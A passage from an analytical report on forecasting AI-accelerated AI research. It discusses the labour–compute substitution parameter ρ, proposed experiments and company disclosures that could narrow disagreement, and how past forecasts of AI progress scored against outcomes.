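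The relationship between labour uplift and the pace of research is better evidence about ρ when uplift is large. With equal weights on labour and compute, raising labour uplift from 10 to 100 makes research 3.2 times faster if ρ is 0, but only 1.6 times faster if ρ is −0.4. This comparison works only if experiment compute stays fixed, because a company that also gives its researchers more chips could mistake the effect of the chips for the effect of the labour.

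Time between releases is a poor measure of time between generations, because companies can release new versions often by giving an existing model more training. New Claude models came out every few months, yet Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, though they were very unsure, that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. A better measure would be the time from when a model starts doing research inside a company to when its successor starts. If that interval settled at three months, it would rule out singular growth, though a very large gain could still follow within a few years.

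There is already some evidence on work that is hard to check. Naam found that the length of tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI grew slowly, which favours moderate models, but the finding covers only four months. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They describe a possible world with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. Slow progress in those fields would count against rapid models of the whole economy. A software-only loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so even lasting slow progress on messy work would count against it only if that work included essential parts of AI research.

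### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think that theory and statistics have already yielded much of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now add more. They propose three kinds:

- Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much software progress comes from better data. Studies of published models cannot separate the two well because researchers did not control which combinations developers used. If data accounts for most of the progress, a software-only takeoff could be less likely.
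- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations they find. A small difference would suggest that chips limit research less than moderate models assume.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with much smaller experiments.

The last experiment would be difficult because showing that a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill also warn that good experimental data can still be used in a bad model. One commenter on their proposal would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job.

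Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with model capability. A company could assign research tasks at random to staff using either an older or a newer model. If completion times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 from task to task, the company would need about 700 tasks with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent gain between two models one ECI point apart. If the models were five points apart and the gain per point were the same, about 30 tasks with each would be enough. Such a trial would still overstate the gain for research as a whole, because research also depends on compute.

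### What companies could publish

Companies could settle some questions without an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies can measure and could feasibly share:

| Requested figure | What outsiders have now | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Uncertain estimates | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
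| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Estimates that mostly assume equal gains at every scale | How much a software-only loop could gain without larger runs |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Total staff numbers | Growth in human research labour |
| Spending on experiment compute, by type of work and year | Rough shares of compute, but not of all R&D spending | How far a shortage of chips limits research |
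| Spending on inference compute for R&D | Almost nothing | How strongly research effort responds to better AI |
| Total yearly R&D spending, with an index of input prices | Compute spending for a few companies | Growth in research effort |
| Results of AI, human and mixed teams on real training problems, with their costs | Benchmarks that differ from real work | AI's own contribution to discoveries |
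| Spending on data | Very few estimates | The role of data in progress |
| Revenue, and how better AI changes the cost of raising money | Occasional revenue figures | The strength of the loop through money and chips |

They also suggest interviewing staff about where AI remains weak. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast efficiency grows inside the companies, how R&D spending divides between inputs, and how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces. The first alone could change the conclusion, because if efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from about 15 to about 7 per cent per ECI point, below the estimated gain of 9.

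Companies have competitive reasons to withhold some of this, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to officials and independent auditors, without having to make every figure public. They say current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for R&D or do not specify which figures to report.

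### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have already made many predictions that can be scored. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in their own *AI 2027* and estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75. The estimate depends on the method. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 per cent, while individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

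The result also depends on which curve is used for comparison. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve its authors had published in a graph. AI's estimated effect on research was behind schedule mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025.

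Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from a wider group over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. *AI 2027* did well by comparison, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its predicted pace.

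Other scores are less one-sided. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close to the actual results on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the other two benchmarks test programming.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
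| FrontierMath, median survey answer | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
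| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Forecasters have underestimated AI before. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an account of a large forecasting tournament, participants also expected language models to score lower than they did on three benchmarks, and superforecasters were again the furthest off. The AI Futures Model's forecast of AI's current speed-up was also too low. These errors are a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on AI progress soon returning to an older, slower trend.

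Progress that beats forecasts is a much weaker reason to expect a takeoff than a rising growth rate. If a forecaster expects a score to double every year and it doubles every six months, the forecast will be far too low even if the growth rate never changes. Todd attributes much of his own error to underestimating the growth rate in this way. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

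FrontierMath shows how little benchmark records reveal about the shape of growth. The ratio of problems solved to problems failed measures progress better than the score, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the score was 2 per cent at the start of 2025, this ratio doubled five times that year and another four and a half times in the first nine months of 2026, a slight acceleration. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24 per cent before 2025 began. Starting from there, the ratio doubled only once in 2025, and its doubling rate in 2026 was more than five times as high.

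Most predictions that forecasters can score also concern benchmarks and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or total economic output by now. The 2025 grades for *AI 2027* cover only the run-up to the takeoff, which the scenario places in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant forecast, still unresolved, from an August 2025 study. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

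### Rescuing a model by changing a parameter

Supporters of either kind of model can reconcile it with almost any single result if they may adjust a parameter afterwards. In a moderate model where a shortage of chips limits research effort, equal weights and a negative ρ cap that effort at 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level. If research effort rose eightfold on a fixed stock of chips, ρ could not be below −1/3. Someone who had assumed −0.4 could switch to −0.3, which would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to about 10. After a 32-fold rise, they would have to move ρ to −0.2 or closer to zero. The model would still have a ceiling, but it would no longer describe moderate acceleration in any useful sense.

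Supporters of rapid models can respond to contrary evidence by predicting a later takeoff. If AI does 95 per cent of research and progress does not accelerate, they can blame the remaining 5 per cent. If AI does all of it and each doubling still takes longer than the last, they can predict that the next architecture will raise r. Forecasts based on time horizons have a similar weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear what time horizon would let AI replace all of a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. If the predicted date passes, a forecaster can therefore say that a longer time horizon is needed.

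Changing a model in response to evidence is reasonable if the new version makes a prediction that could fail. Lifland and colleagues filtered their simulations after METR's assessment, but this did not test their model, because with enough varied simulations, some will match almost any result. Their new forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 can be tested. It will have failed if 2027 ends with neither a SAR nor a substantial deliberate slowdown, though they would need to say in advance how large a slowdown counts.

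Testing several predictions together makes it harder to explain away a failed one by adjusting a parameter. Suppose a company reaches a labour uplift of 100 and its research goes ten times faster on the same chips. A moderate modeller could explain this by changing ρ from −0.4 to 0. But at that uplift, doubling the chips would make research 1.8 times as fast if ρ were −0.4 and only 1.4 times as fast if it were 0. The company could check the new value by giving some teams twice as many chips as others.
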